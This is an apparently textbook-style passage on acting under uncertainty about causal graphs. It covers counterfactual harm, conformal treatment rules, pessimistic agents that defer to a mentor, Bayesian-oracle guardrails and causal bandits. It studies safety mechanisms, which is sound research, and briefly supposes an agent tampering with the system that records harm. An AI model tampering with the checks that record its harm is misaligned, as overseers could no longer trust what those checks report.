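An agency that can't find a well-founded probability for graph A could leave things as they are unless a change looks good under every graph it takes seriously. It then needs a default action for when no other action passes this test, such as leaving people to choose or asking someone. It also needs a plausible set, which is the set of graphs it checks, usually those with enough posterior probability.

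### Two tests for leaving the default

An agent can require an action to be better than the default under every graph in the plausible set. In the training example, the default of leaving people to choose is worth 42.5. Training everyone is worth more only under graph A, and training no one is worth more only under graph B, so neither meets the requirement. The agency also can't meet it by training a random share q and barring the rest. That is worth 30 + 25q under A, which exceeds 42.5 only when q is above a half, and 50 − 15q under B, which exceeds 42.5 only when q is below a half.

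This result can change with the cost of training. If training costs c per trainee, leaving people to choose is worth 50 − c/2, so the policy of training no one passes under both graphs once c is above 40. The policy of training everyone fails at any positive cost, because under B the agency would buy more courses that do nothing.

The rule resembles maximin, but it compares each action with the default under each graph separately. When the agency added a possible recession to its list, maximin favoured training no one. Under the better-than-default test, the agency would still let people choose whether to train, because barring them from training would make things worse if A were true.

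Alternatively, the agent can require the probability of harm to stay below a limit under every graph. This test and the previous one can give different results. Suppose the agency counts any fall in the employment rate below today's 50% as harm. Training everyone then passes this test, because employment rises to 70% under A and stays at 50% under B, although it failed the other test because of its cost. An action can also do better than the default on average under every graph but still exceed a harm limit, if most people gain and some lose.

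### What counts as harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under the default action. If U is the person's utility after the action and U* is the utility they would have had under the default, the harm is the expected value of max(0, U* − U). The benefit is the expected value of max(0, U − U*). Every loss counts towards harm and every gain towards benefit, so

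expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. An agent that looks only at survival rates can't tell the treatments apart. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the harm from the agent's utility, where λ measures how averse the agent is to doing harm. The agent then prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

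Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. Cancelling removes all the risk, but it costs her money whenever the investment would have returned more than $80, so its expected harm is about $51 compared with leaving the investment alone. Multiplying by 20 adds $1,900 to the expected return and has an expected harm of about $158, so the assistant would prefer the safe $10 only if λ, the weight it gives to expected harm, were above about 12.

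The agency can't calculate harm from employment rates, even if it is certain of graph A. Of every 100 people, 50 don't train now, and 15 of those find work. Under A, 35 of the 50 would find work if they trained. Training might help 20 people and harm nobody, or it might stop all 15 from finding work and help the other 35. In both cases, the number helped minus the number harmed is 20. A randomised trial could not show which case is true, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without training. The agency could rule out harm by assuming that training never prevents anyone from finding a job, or by becoming certain of graph B, under which training changes nobody's employment.

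The choice of default matters just as much. Under graph A, training no one would leave between 20 and 35 people in every 100 without jobs they would have had if left to choose whether to train, but it would harm nobody compared with never having had a programme. Richens and colleagues suggest that the natural comparison is a placebo when measuring the harm done by a medicine, and a standard clinical policy when measuring the harm done by a negligent decision.

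### Treatment rules with a limit on harm

Recent statistical work puts harm limits into rules for deciding whom to treat. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) limits the probability that the rule treats a person who would have done better untreated. With a limit of 2.5%, a rule applied to 1,000 new people should harm at most 25 of them on average.

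One method tests, for each new person, the hypothesis that treatment would harm them. Nobody can observe harm directly, so the method uses past cases in which harm was possible. These are treated people with bad outcomes, who might have done well untreated, and untreated people with good outcomes, who might have done badly if treated. For each kind of person, the method relies on whichever group gives the sharper indication of harm. It treats the new person if they look safer than nearly all of these cases. In a randomised experiment, the test's error guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the models that predict outcomes are inaccurate. With observational data, it holds approximately in large samples if there are no hidden common causes and the analyst has a good model of either who gets treated or the outcomes.

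Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards. They set the harm limit at 2.5% and compared several rules on 667 participants they had held back:

| Rule | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
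| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal rule, aiming for the best outcomes | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |
| Conformal rule, aiming to treat the most people | 615 | 2.07% | 25.0% |

The conformal rules reduced the rate of good outcomes by only about two percentage points. But harm is unobservable, so the harm figures are estimates of an upper bound on it, and the 3.92% estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points. Treating everyone might therefore have stayed within the allowed limit.

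Information about individuals made this possible. The overall rates alone couldn't rule out harm to up to 10% of people, which is everyone who would have had a good outcome without the persuasion. The agency has no information about individuals. If graph A holds, training could harm up to 30% of the people who don't train now, so with a 2.5% limit on harm, the agency could train only about 8% of them, despite an average gain of 40 points.

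Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, instead limit the share of treated people who have a bad outcome. They focus on treatments with serious side effects, which they consider an unnecessary harm to patients who don't benefit. In their example, 80% of untreated patients fail to recover, whatever their age, compared with 50% of treated 80-year-olds. Treating 80-year-olds improves their recovery rate, but half of them suffer the side effects without recovering.

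Their method uses half of the data to find treatment rules and the other half to calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of bad outcomes. It allows for hidden common causes by letting the odds of treatment be wrong by up to a chosen factor, much like the limit Λ on hidden traits. In simulations with a hidden cause that shifted the odds by up to a factor of two, the share of bad outcomes stayed within the set limit when the analyst allowed for that factor, but not when the analyst assumed there was no hidden cause.

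Ek and Zachariah also used data on 4,218 first-grade students in Tennessee, from a trial that assigned them to small or regular classes. They counted a test score at or below the median as a bad outcome. With a low tolerance, the method put nobody in a small class, and with a high tolerance, it put everybody in a small class. A score at or below the median is an odd measure of harm for small classes, which have no obvious side effects. Under the counterfactual definition, a small class harms a student only if the student would have done better in a regular one.

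### Abstaining when the graphs disagree

These treatment rules start from a single causal graph, whereas Mohsin and colleagues give a rule for a list of candidate graphs. The analyst calculates an interval for the effect under each graph, then takes the range from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. The agent acts if the whole range is above zero, acts in the opposite direction if the whole range is below zero, and otherwise abstains. Compared with leaving people to choose, training everyone gains 12.5 under graph A and loses 7.5 under graph B, so the range includes zero and the agency abstains.

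The rule comes with a limit on how often the agent both acts and does harm, where harm means a benefit of zero or less. Let p be the probability that the original list contains the true graph, and δ the permitted probability of discarding the true graph when narrowing the list. If the agent knows the benefit under each remaining graph,

P(the agent acts and does harm) ≤ 1 − p + δ.

The agent acts only if the benefit is positive under every graph on its list, so it can do harm only when the true graph is missing from the list. If the agent has to estimate the benefits, its chance of doing harm is at most the probability that the true graph is missing plus the probability that its intervals are wrong.

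With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.03, the limit is 8% of all decisions, including decisions not to act. The share of the agent's actions that do harm can be much higher. An agent that acted in only 10% of cases could do harm in 80% of those cases and still be within the limit.

Mohsin and colleagues measured both quantities for exact equivalence classes and for lists learned from data, with and without discarding every graph that disagreed with any of a language model's proposed directions. The last column divides the harmful decisions by the decisions to act:

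| List | Graphs kept | Acted | Acted and did harm | Share of actions that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact class | All | 62.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact class | No disagreements | 61.0% | 0.35% | 0.6% |
| Learned | All | 79.6% | 1.32% | 1.7% |
| Learned | No disagreements | 59.0% | 1.23% | 2.1% |

The learned lists almost never contained the true graph, so the theoretical limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Even so, the agent rarely did harm, presumably because wrong graphs often gave the effect the right sign. On the learned lists, discarding graphs made the agent act less often, but a slightly larger share of its actions did harm. An agent that abstains more is therefore not necessarily safer when it acts. For the exact classes, the researchers tested only treatments that affected the outcome, so the agent could not err by acting on a treatment with no effect.

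### A dangerous model with a probability of 2%

Under the rules so far, any graph on the list can be enough to rule out an action. This may be too strict when the graph is very improbable. Suppose an agent has three models of what an action would do and will act only if the probability of harm is at most 1%.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
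| Probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.00076 | 0.008 |

The products add up to 0.0094, so the action passes if the agent averages over the models. It also passes under models 1 and 2 separately, but it fails by a wide margin under model 3.

An agent that trusts its posterior and will act only once has a good case for averaging, because 0.94% is then its probability of doing harm. The case is weaker if the agent will repeat the action. Over 1,000 uses it should expect about nine harmful ones, but the number would be about one if model 1 is true, two if model 2 is true and 400 if model 3 is true.

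The agent can learn from its mistakes if it can detect them and survives them. A single harmful outcome would raise the probability of model 3 from 2% to about 85%, and the agent could then stop. Letting model 3 alone rule out an action therefore makes most sense when the harm is irreversible or hard to detect.

### A pessimistic learner with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised artificial agent that keeps choosing actions while it learns about its environment. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent uses world-models, each of which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history and any action. A causal graph with its numbers filled in could serve as a world-model, but a world-model doesn't need a graph. The agent has a mentor, such as a human or a policy already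 known to be safe, who can choose an action on its behalf.

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable world-models, one at a time, until their total probability exceeds a fixed fraction β.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
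4. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and works out how much reward the mentor's behaviour would earn in that world.
5. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

With the three models above, the agent consults model 3 only if β is at least 0.98.

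Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's real policy is among its models of the mentor, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive amount. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They do not show how long either takes. They point out that the usual guarantees on total losses are impossible in such general environments, because the agent may never recover from a single bad action.

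Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For any such event E, we can define a twin of the true world-model that matches it until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, the two models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, just as it did for graphs A and B. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Every action that would cause E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

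Let w be the prior probability of the true model and c the ratio of the twin's prior to w. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

The designers don't have to know what E is or how to describe it. The main condition is that checking whether E has happened takes no more computation than the agent's class of world-models permits. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. If w rose to 0.5, a β of 0.9995 would be enough.

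The theorem applies to good events as well as catastrophes, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do something new and useful either. It can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

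The paper reports no experiments with the agent. Nobody could run it with a realistic class of world-models because computing the posterior would take too long.

### Bounding harm under the unknown true theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) also consult cautious models, but use them to check individual actions. Another system proposes an action, and a guardrail blocks it if the probability of harm may be too high. They call the models theories, and like Cohen and Hutter's world-models, these can be any probabilistic account of the data, with or without a causal graph.

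They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If every member is equally credible, the only way to be sure of not underestimating the danger is to go by the member who predicts the most harm. In practice some members are more credible than others, so the guardrail also uses their posterior probabilities.

Their simplest result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each action, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. After enough observations, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as under the true theory. In the three-model example, model 3 has the largest product, 0.008, so the guardrail uses model 3's probability of harm and blocks the action. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

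It also assumes that no two theories imply the same distribution of data, so that the posterior eventually converges on the true one. Graphs in the same equivalence class, such as A and B, violate this assumption. If B were true but A had the larger product, the guardrail would use the wrong graph no matter how many records it had.

A further result drops both assumptions and requires only that the true theory has a prior probability π above zero. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δπ, however long the agent collects data. The guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose posterior probability is below that level. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.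 If α is less than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, and the highest probability of harm among the kept theories is an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

Model 3 has a probability of 0.02, and the three models' probabilities sum to 1, so the guardrail includes model 3 only if α is at most 0.02. At α = 0.05, the guardrail uses only models 1 and 2. The highest probability of harm under either is 0.002, so it allows the action. At α = 0.01, it also includes model 3 and blocks the action. If the agent gave each model a prior of one third and wants the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α has to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017, so the guardrail has to include model 3.

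Bengio and colleagues tested each of their guardrails in 10,000 episodes of a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that match a hidden list. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and learns from the rewards it receives. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every action.

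The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. Lowering α to near 0 made it block almost everything, so there were few deaths but little reward. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as cautious as one with a very low α. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the more complicated rule to averaging in a game like this, where the agent can list every theory and compute the posterior exactly.

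The experiment also exposed a weakness in any limit on single actions, which is that risk accumulates. An agent that will act many times therefore needs a limit on its total risk. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, which would normally be unknown, the agent died often when the limit was 10% per action. If each action carries exactly a 10% risk of death, the probability of dying within 25 steps is 93%. At 1% per action, it is still 22%.

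Another example is an agent that might tamper with the system that records harm. Under one theory the agent has to avoid harm, and under the other it has to avoid recorded harm. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data from that period cannot favour the true one. With a low enough α, the guardrail uses both theories, and it can block a first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

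### The price of agreement

Adding a graph to the plausible set can only remove options. With graphs A and B, training no one became better than the default once a course cost more than 40. Adding graph C raises that threshold to 70, because under C banning the courses could reduce employment to 15%. Training everyone would not count as safe under C even if the courses were free, since employment could fall to 35%. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theory that fits all the data may imply that a harmless action is dangerous, and they have no limit on how much an agent would lose by avoiding that action.

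They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. That helps if the mentor does things the agent would be afraid to try. A mentor who always left people to choose would only produce more records like the ones the agency already has, which can't distinguish A from B.

The default may itself be dangerous. Suppose a hospital has only treatment 2, which cures 80% of patients and kills 20%. Its counterfactual harm is 10%, so under a 1% limit the hospital would leave everyone untreated, and 50% of patients would die instead of 20%. The default meets any such limit because its harm relative to itself is zero.

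The better-than-default test would approve treatment 2, but it has a different bias towards the status quo. If the agency already trained everyone, switching to either of the other options would make things worse under A, so it would keep training everyone. If it already trained no one, any change would make things worse under B, so it would still train no one. With A and B on the list, the agency keeps whichever policy it already has. This may be reasonable if changing policy is costly or hard to reverse, but otherwise the programme's history is a poor reason for choosing between options.

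All of the guarantees also assume that the true model is on the list. If it is missing and the data are independent draws, the posterior settles on the models whose predictions are closest to the truth overall, which may still be badly wrong about a rare harm. Cohen and Hutter reduce this danger by considering an enormous class of models, such as every one that a computer could simulate. But the more models the agent spreads its prior over, the less probability the true one gets, and the closer β has to be to 1, which makes the agent more cautious. A larger class also makes the calculations harder.

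Finally, the decision can depend on an arbitrary cut-off. In the three-model case, lowering α from 0.021 to 0.019 changes the decision even though the evidence is the same. The agent could derive α from the risk it will accept and the prior probability of the true theory, but it doesn't know which theory is true. If it gave model 3 a prior of only 0.02 and wanted a 95% guarantee of protection in case that model is true, it would need an α below 0.001.

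The result also depends on how the agent divides up its models. Suppose it splits model 3 into four variants, each with a probability of 0.005 and the same 40% chance of harm. At α = 0.01 the guardrail kept model 3, but it drops all four variants and allows the action. Cohen and Hutter's method is less sensitive to the split because it adds models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability. With β = 0.99, the agent would still consult three of the variants. Averaging isn't affected, since the four variants together contribute the same 0.008 as model 3 did.

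## Whether to experiment before committing

The agency's records can't help it choose between graphs A and B, because they all describe people who decided for themselves whether to train. If the agency picks someone at random and trains them, that person has a 70% chance of finding work under A and a 50% chance under B. An experiment like this is worth running if its result could change what the agency does and the expected improvement exceeds the cost.

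### What the answer is worth

Suppose A has a probability of 0.4, so training everyone has the highest average value, at 43 per person. If the agency could first learn for certain which graph is true, it would train everyone under A and no one under B, for an average of 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 50 = 52. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, which here is 52 − 43 = 9 per person. No evidence about which of the two graphs is true can be worth more than that.

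One trained person gives much weaker evidence. Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, derives the update from Bayes' rule. If X → Y starts with probability p and Y → X with 1 − p, then after the agent sets X to x and sees the outcome y, the probability of X → Y is

P(y | x) × p / [P(y | x) × p + P(y) × (1 − p)].

If the trained person finds work, the updated probability is 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48. If not, it is 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.29.

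| Result | Chance of this result | New probability of A | Best option | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds work | 58% | 0.48 | Train everyone | 44.7 |
| Does not | 42% | 0.29 | Train no one | 44.3 |

The average value is 44.5, so training one randomly chosen person is worth 1.5 for every person the later decision affects. Barring one randomly chosen person from training is worth just as much, though in that case finding work lowers the probability of A to 0.29 and not finding work raises it to 0.48. Observing someone who chooses whether to train is worth nothing, because each combination of training and work has the same probability under A as under B.

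The agency learns only when it sees the result of its action. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) has a similar example, in which someone wonders whether the weather controls a barometer or the barometer controls the weather. The paper shows that the two hypotheses stay tied if she only observes a reading, and that forcing the needle to "low" doesn't separate them either. But if she then looks at the weather and it stays fine, the weather probably controls the barometer.

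Larger experiments are worth more, though the gain per person tested shrinks:

| People trained at random | Value of the results, per person affected later |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 8.6 |
| Certainty about the graph | 9 |

A small experiment can also have no value. If the probability of A starts at 0.6 and one trained person fails to find work, it falls only to 0.47. The agency would still train everyone, so it gains nothing from the test. A second failure would lower the probability to 0.35 and change the choice. An agency that judged each test separately would never run the first one, even though a large trial could be worth almost 6 per person.

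The main drawback of experimenting in this example is delay. At p = 0.4, training has a higher expected value than the alternatives, so the people in the experiment lose nothing on average. But if 10,000 people become eligible each year and the agency leaves the rest to choose while it waits a year for the results, it gives up 43 − 42.5 = 0.5 per person, or 5,000 in total, which is the value of 50 jobs. It then gains about 8.6 per person, or 86,000, in every later year. The experiment would be a bad idea only if it were very expensive to run or the programme were about to end.

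These figures depend on having only two graphs, each with a definite prediction. Ortega (2011) argues in *Bayesian Causal Induction* that learning causal direction generally requires both interventions and constraints on the hypotheses. Under graph C, employment could be from 35% to 85% if everyone trained, so one person finding work is weak evidence. The agency would also have to bar some people from training, because under C the result of training everyone doesn't determine the result of training no one. With 100 people in each group, it could estimate the effect with a standard error of about 7 percentage points under any of the three graphs.

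### Mistakes that good results never expose

An agent that acts and observes the results doesn't always learn the truth. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that is unsure which causal model is true. In each period it intervenes on some variables, observes some of the results and updates its beliefs. It values actions for their immediate payoff and for the information they provide. Even so, it can reach a steady state in which its beliefs explain every result it observes from its best action but may still be false.

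One example is an imaginary tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, and nobody ever skips the prayer to see what happens. A contrasting example is a story about colonial India, in which a governor paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The number of cobras rose, so the governor found out that his model was wrong.

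The agency could end up like the tribe. Suppose it is certain of graph A, trains everyone, and sees 70% of people find work, as it expected. If graph C is true, 60% might have found work without the courses, perhaps because the courses hold back some of the people who now volunteer. Training no one would then be worth 60 instead of 55, but the agency would see nothing to make it doubt A. It would have to bar a few people from training to find out, and it sees no reason to do that while it is certain of A.

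An agent can avoid committing fully to its current beliefs by occasionally acting at random. In *Causal Structure Learning* (2020), the agent has a belief about each possible arrow, uses those beliefs to form a graph, and mixes random actions with the action that looks best in that graph. Acting at random means passing up the action that looks best, so the agent has to decide how often to do it.

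### Whether more records would help

Before running an experiment, an agent should check whether more observational data could answer the question. Rahman and colleagues' method, described in the first section, checks this by finding the common part of an effect's range, which more observational data will probably never rule out.

Under this method, if even the lowest effect in the whole range favours an action, the agent takes it. If the common part contains effects on both sides of the decision threshold, the agent measures another variable. Otherwise it collects more records, on the assumption that this is cheaper than measuring a new variable.

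In a simulation with a threshold of zero, 1,000 records of a treatment and an outcome gave a common part from −0.26 to 0.56. Ordinary bounding methods gave about −0.35 to 0.64 and didn't show how much of that range was due to the small sample. Rahman and colleagues therefore added an instrument, which narrowed the common part to between 0.02 and 0.44. After they added a second instrument, the lower end of the effect's range was somewhere between −0.08 and 0.20, so more records could plausibly settle the choice. With 10,000 records, the whole range was above zero at 90% confidence.

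The same paper also analyses about 92,000 family records to study whether having more than two children affects whether a mother works. For the probability that a mother would work if she had more than two children, the range shared by all distributions in the confidence set was 0.20 to 0.87 with 1,000 records and 0.14 to 0.87 with all of them. The extra records reduced the sampling error but did not remove the ambiguity. The shared range widened because a smaller confidence set contains fewer distributions that could disagree.

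Rahman and colleagues' instrument was whether the first two children were the same sex, since parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. With 1,000 records, the instrument narrowed the common part to between 0.32 and 0.77, far more than the other 91,000 records had done without it. With 2,000 records and the instrument, the effect itself still ranged from −0.33 to 0.22 in the common part. Rahman and colleagues read their bounds as suggesting a negative effect, in line with an earlier study, but this range includes zero, so the sign remains uncertain.

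The calculation is approximate because the program can't check every distribution in the confidence set, so it trains neural networks on about 100 of them. If it misses some that matter, the common part will look too wide and the whole range too narrow. The agent might then give up on collecting records too early, or choose an action that the data don't yet support.

The method also assumes that the agent knows the graph, so the agency can't use it to choose between A and B. More simply, the agency can ask whether it would still be unsure what to do if its table were exactly right. If so, it needs a different kind of data. Data on distance from the training centre would not be enough under graph C, because the resulting range of −2 to 58 points still includes the threshold of 15. A randomised trial would give a direct estimate.

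### Choosing an experiment for the decision

The experiment that teaches an agent most about the graph isn't always the best one for its decision. Take the three equivalent graphs with training X, skill Z and work Y, and give each a probability of one third:

| Graph | If the agency sets training | If the agency sets skill |
|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | Skill and work respond | Only work responds |
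| X ← Z → Y | Nothing responds | Training and work respond |
| X ← Z ← Y | Nothing responds | Only training responds |

With enough people, an experiment on skill would identify the graph completely, while an experiment on training would leave the last two graphs equally likely. The first would provide about 1.58 bits of information and the second about 0.92. But the agency only needs to know whether training affects work, which either experiment would show. It should therefore run the cheaper one, probably the training experiment, since assigning people to a course is much easier than setting their skill directly.

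Herlau's method chooses interventions by expected information. For a pair of variables, it favours setting X to a value x for which P(Y | X=x) is furthest, on a particular measure, from P(Y). In 100,000 simulated problems with eight values per variable, this gave about twice as much evidence for the true direction as random choices did. The method suits a scientist who wants to know the direction for its own sake, but it doesn't take payoffs into account. If training cost 45 per trainee, training no one would be best under both A and B, so the agency should pay nothing for an experiment, even though the experiment would score just as highly on Herlau's measure as before.

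### Experimenting while the costs add up

An agent that makes the same kind of decision many times can learn as it goes. In a bandit problem, the agent picks one action in each round and receives a random reward. In a causal bandit, the actions are interventions on variables in a causal graph, and the reward is another variable in the graph. Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), in *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure*, mention marketers who adjust features of their emails to attract customers, and doctors who adjust the doses of several drugs.

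Researchers usually judge the agent by its cumulative regret over T rounds,

R_T = T × μ* − Σ μ(a_t), with the sum running over the rounds t = 1, …, T,

where μ* is the expected reward of the best action and μ(a_t) that of the action the agent took in round t. Experiments count against the agent whenever they earn less than the best action would have. This differs from simple regret, which counts only how far the agent's final recommendation falls short.

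The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, is a standard way to keep cumulative regret low. For each action, the agent calculates the highest expected reward that is still plausible given the results so far, then picks the action with the highest value. It therefore tries uncertain actions early and drops them once they have clearly done badly. UCB needs no causal graph, but its regret grows with the number of actions.

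Suppose an email has n features, each with K settings, and a marketer can change one feature in each of T rounds. The worst-case regret of a standard method is roughly proportional to √(nKT). If the marketer knew that only one feature directly affected sales, and knew which one, the regret would be roughly proportional to √(KT), or about a tenth as much with 100 features.

Lu and colleagues get close to the lower figure without knowing the graph in advance. In the simplest case, the graph is a tree, and the agent has already used observational data to find which variables are linked. The agent intervenes on a variable near the middle of the tree. If the reward changes, its direct cause is that variable or something downstream of it; otherwise, the agent can rule all of those out. Repeating this with central variables roughly halves the search at each step. Once the agent has found the direct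 cause, it uses UCB to choose among that variable's settings, often without having learned the direction of many of the other arrows.

The extra regret from the search provably grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of features, ignoring smaller factors, but it can still be very large. Suppose there are 100 features with two settings each, no feature has more than three neighbours, and every effect the agent must detect is at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 95% guarantee, the paper's formula requires the agent to repeat each test about 33,000 times and allows up to about 2.2 million interventions for the whole search. The regret guarantee is better than a standard method's only over extremely long runs.

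The minimum effect size is essential because, as Lu and colleagues show, no method can improve on √(nKT) in the worst case if the effects of one variable on another, or on the reward, can be arbitrarily small. They also assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the reward has a single direct cause, although they suggest repeating the search if it has several.

*Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) drops the requirement to know which variables are linked. The agent picks a variable at random, intervenes on it, observes which others respond, and uses the reward to decide which part of the graph to search next. The paper gives an exact formula for the expected number of variables the agent has to test, which is about nine for a chain of 100 variables with the reward's cause in the middle. In some other graphs, the agent may have to test many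 more.

The price of not knowing the graph is different when interventions only change how a variable responds to its causes, instead of fixing its value. For example, a firm might make its sales staff respond faster to enquiries without controlling how many enquiries arrive. In this case, all the causal paths to the reward stay open, so it is not enough to find the reward's direct causes. Yan and Tajer (2024), in *Linear Causal Bandits*, study this problem for linear models. If no variable has more than d direct causes and the longest causal path has L arrows, the part of their regret bound that grows with time is

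- d^(L − ½) × √T if the agent knows the graph
- (κd)^(L − ½) × √T if it doesn't, where κ is a constant above 1.

If κ were 1.5 and L were 4, not knowing the graph would multiply this part of the bound by about 4. The bound also includes a one-off term that grows with the number of variables but matters less as the rounds go by. Yan and Tajer prove that no method can do better than d^(L − 3/2) × √T in the worst case, so even an agent that knows the graph does worse when causal paths are long. Their method assumes that each intervention shifts the average of every downstream variable by at least a known amount.

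### When learning the graph gets in the way

These three methods look for causal structure first, then use it to earn rewards. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, ask whether the first step is necessary. They allow any form of causal effect, assume no hidden common causes, and let the agent fix up to m of the n variables in each round. The reward has k direct causes.

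In one constructed example, learning what causes the reward conflicts with collecting it. Every variable is 0 unless the agent changes it. If the agent sets all k direct causes of the reward to 1, every other variable also becomes 1 and the expected reward is 1. Any other action has an expected reward of 0. An agent that has found the best action sees only 1s, so it can't tell which variables are responsible for the reward. To find out, it has to take actions with an expected reward of 0.

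Their theorem shows that if an agent's probability of misidentifying the direct causes shrinks at least as fast as exp(−T^α), its regret in the worst of these cases grows at least as fast as T^α. At α = 1, the agent permanently loses a fixed share of the possible reward. But an agent could compromise by experimenting for only the first √T rounds and then exploiting what it had learned. Its probability of error would still shrink very quickly, and its regret would be of order √T, which is the usual growth rate in these problems.

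Shahverdikondori and colleagues say they made the example degenerate on purpose. If every variable sometimes took other values by chance, an agent taking the best action would also learn which of those changes didn't matter, and the conflict would probably be weaker.

Their more practical result is that an agent can often do well without learning the graph. Suppose a machine has ten two-way switches, only two of which affect the output, and the agent can set all ten at once. There are 1,024 combinations, and a quarter of them have the two important switches in the best position. If the agent has 10,000 rounds, their method picks about 18 combinations at random and runs UCB on those. The chance that none of the 18 is a best combination is about half a percent. The agent ends up with a combination that works without learning which two switches matter.

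When the agent can set every variable, as here, the worst-case regret is of order √(Tℓ^k), where ℓ is the number of values each variable can take, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is the same rate as for an agent that knows the direct causes from the start. If it can set only m variables, with m at least k, the rate rises to

√(T × ℓ^k × C(n,k)/C(m,k)),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n. This rate is nearly the best possible if ℓ is not small compared with k, and knowing every arrow among the other variables does not improve it. If m is smaller than k, no method has a better worst-case rate than UCB on every available action.

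These rates assume that the agent knows k. If it doesn't, no method can match them for every k at once, because doing better when few variables matter means doing worse when many do. In tests with eight variables and one direct cause, their methods had less than a twentieth of the regret of either plain UCB or Konobeev and colleagues' method. However, the versions they tested reuse data in ways their proofs don't cover, and they warn that one of these changes could cause high regret in some cases.

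### Agents that must cope with change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that any agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an investor can bet that a random person will find work, winning 60 if they do and losing 40 if they don't. The bet is worth taking when the employment rate is above 40%. The investor then learns that the government has assigned a random share q of people to training and barred the rest. Under graph A, employment is 30% + 40% × q, so a good investor starts betting when q passes 25%. Under graph B, employment is always 50%, so a good investor always bets. Someone who saw only the investor's choices at different values of q could work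 out which graph those choices fit, and how strong the effect was.

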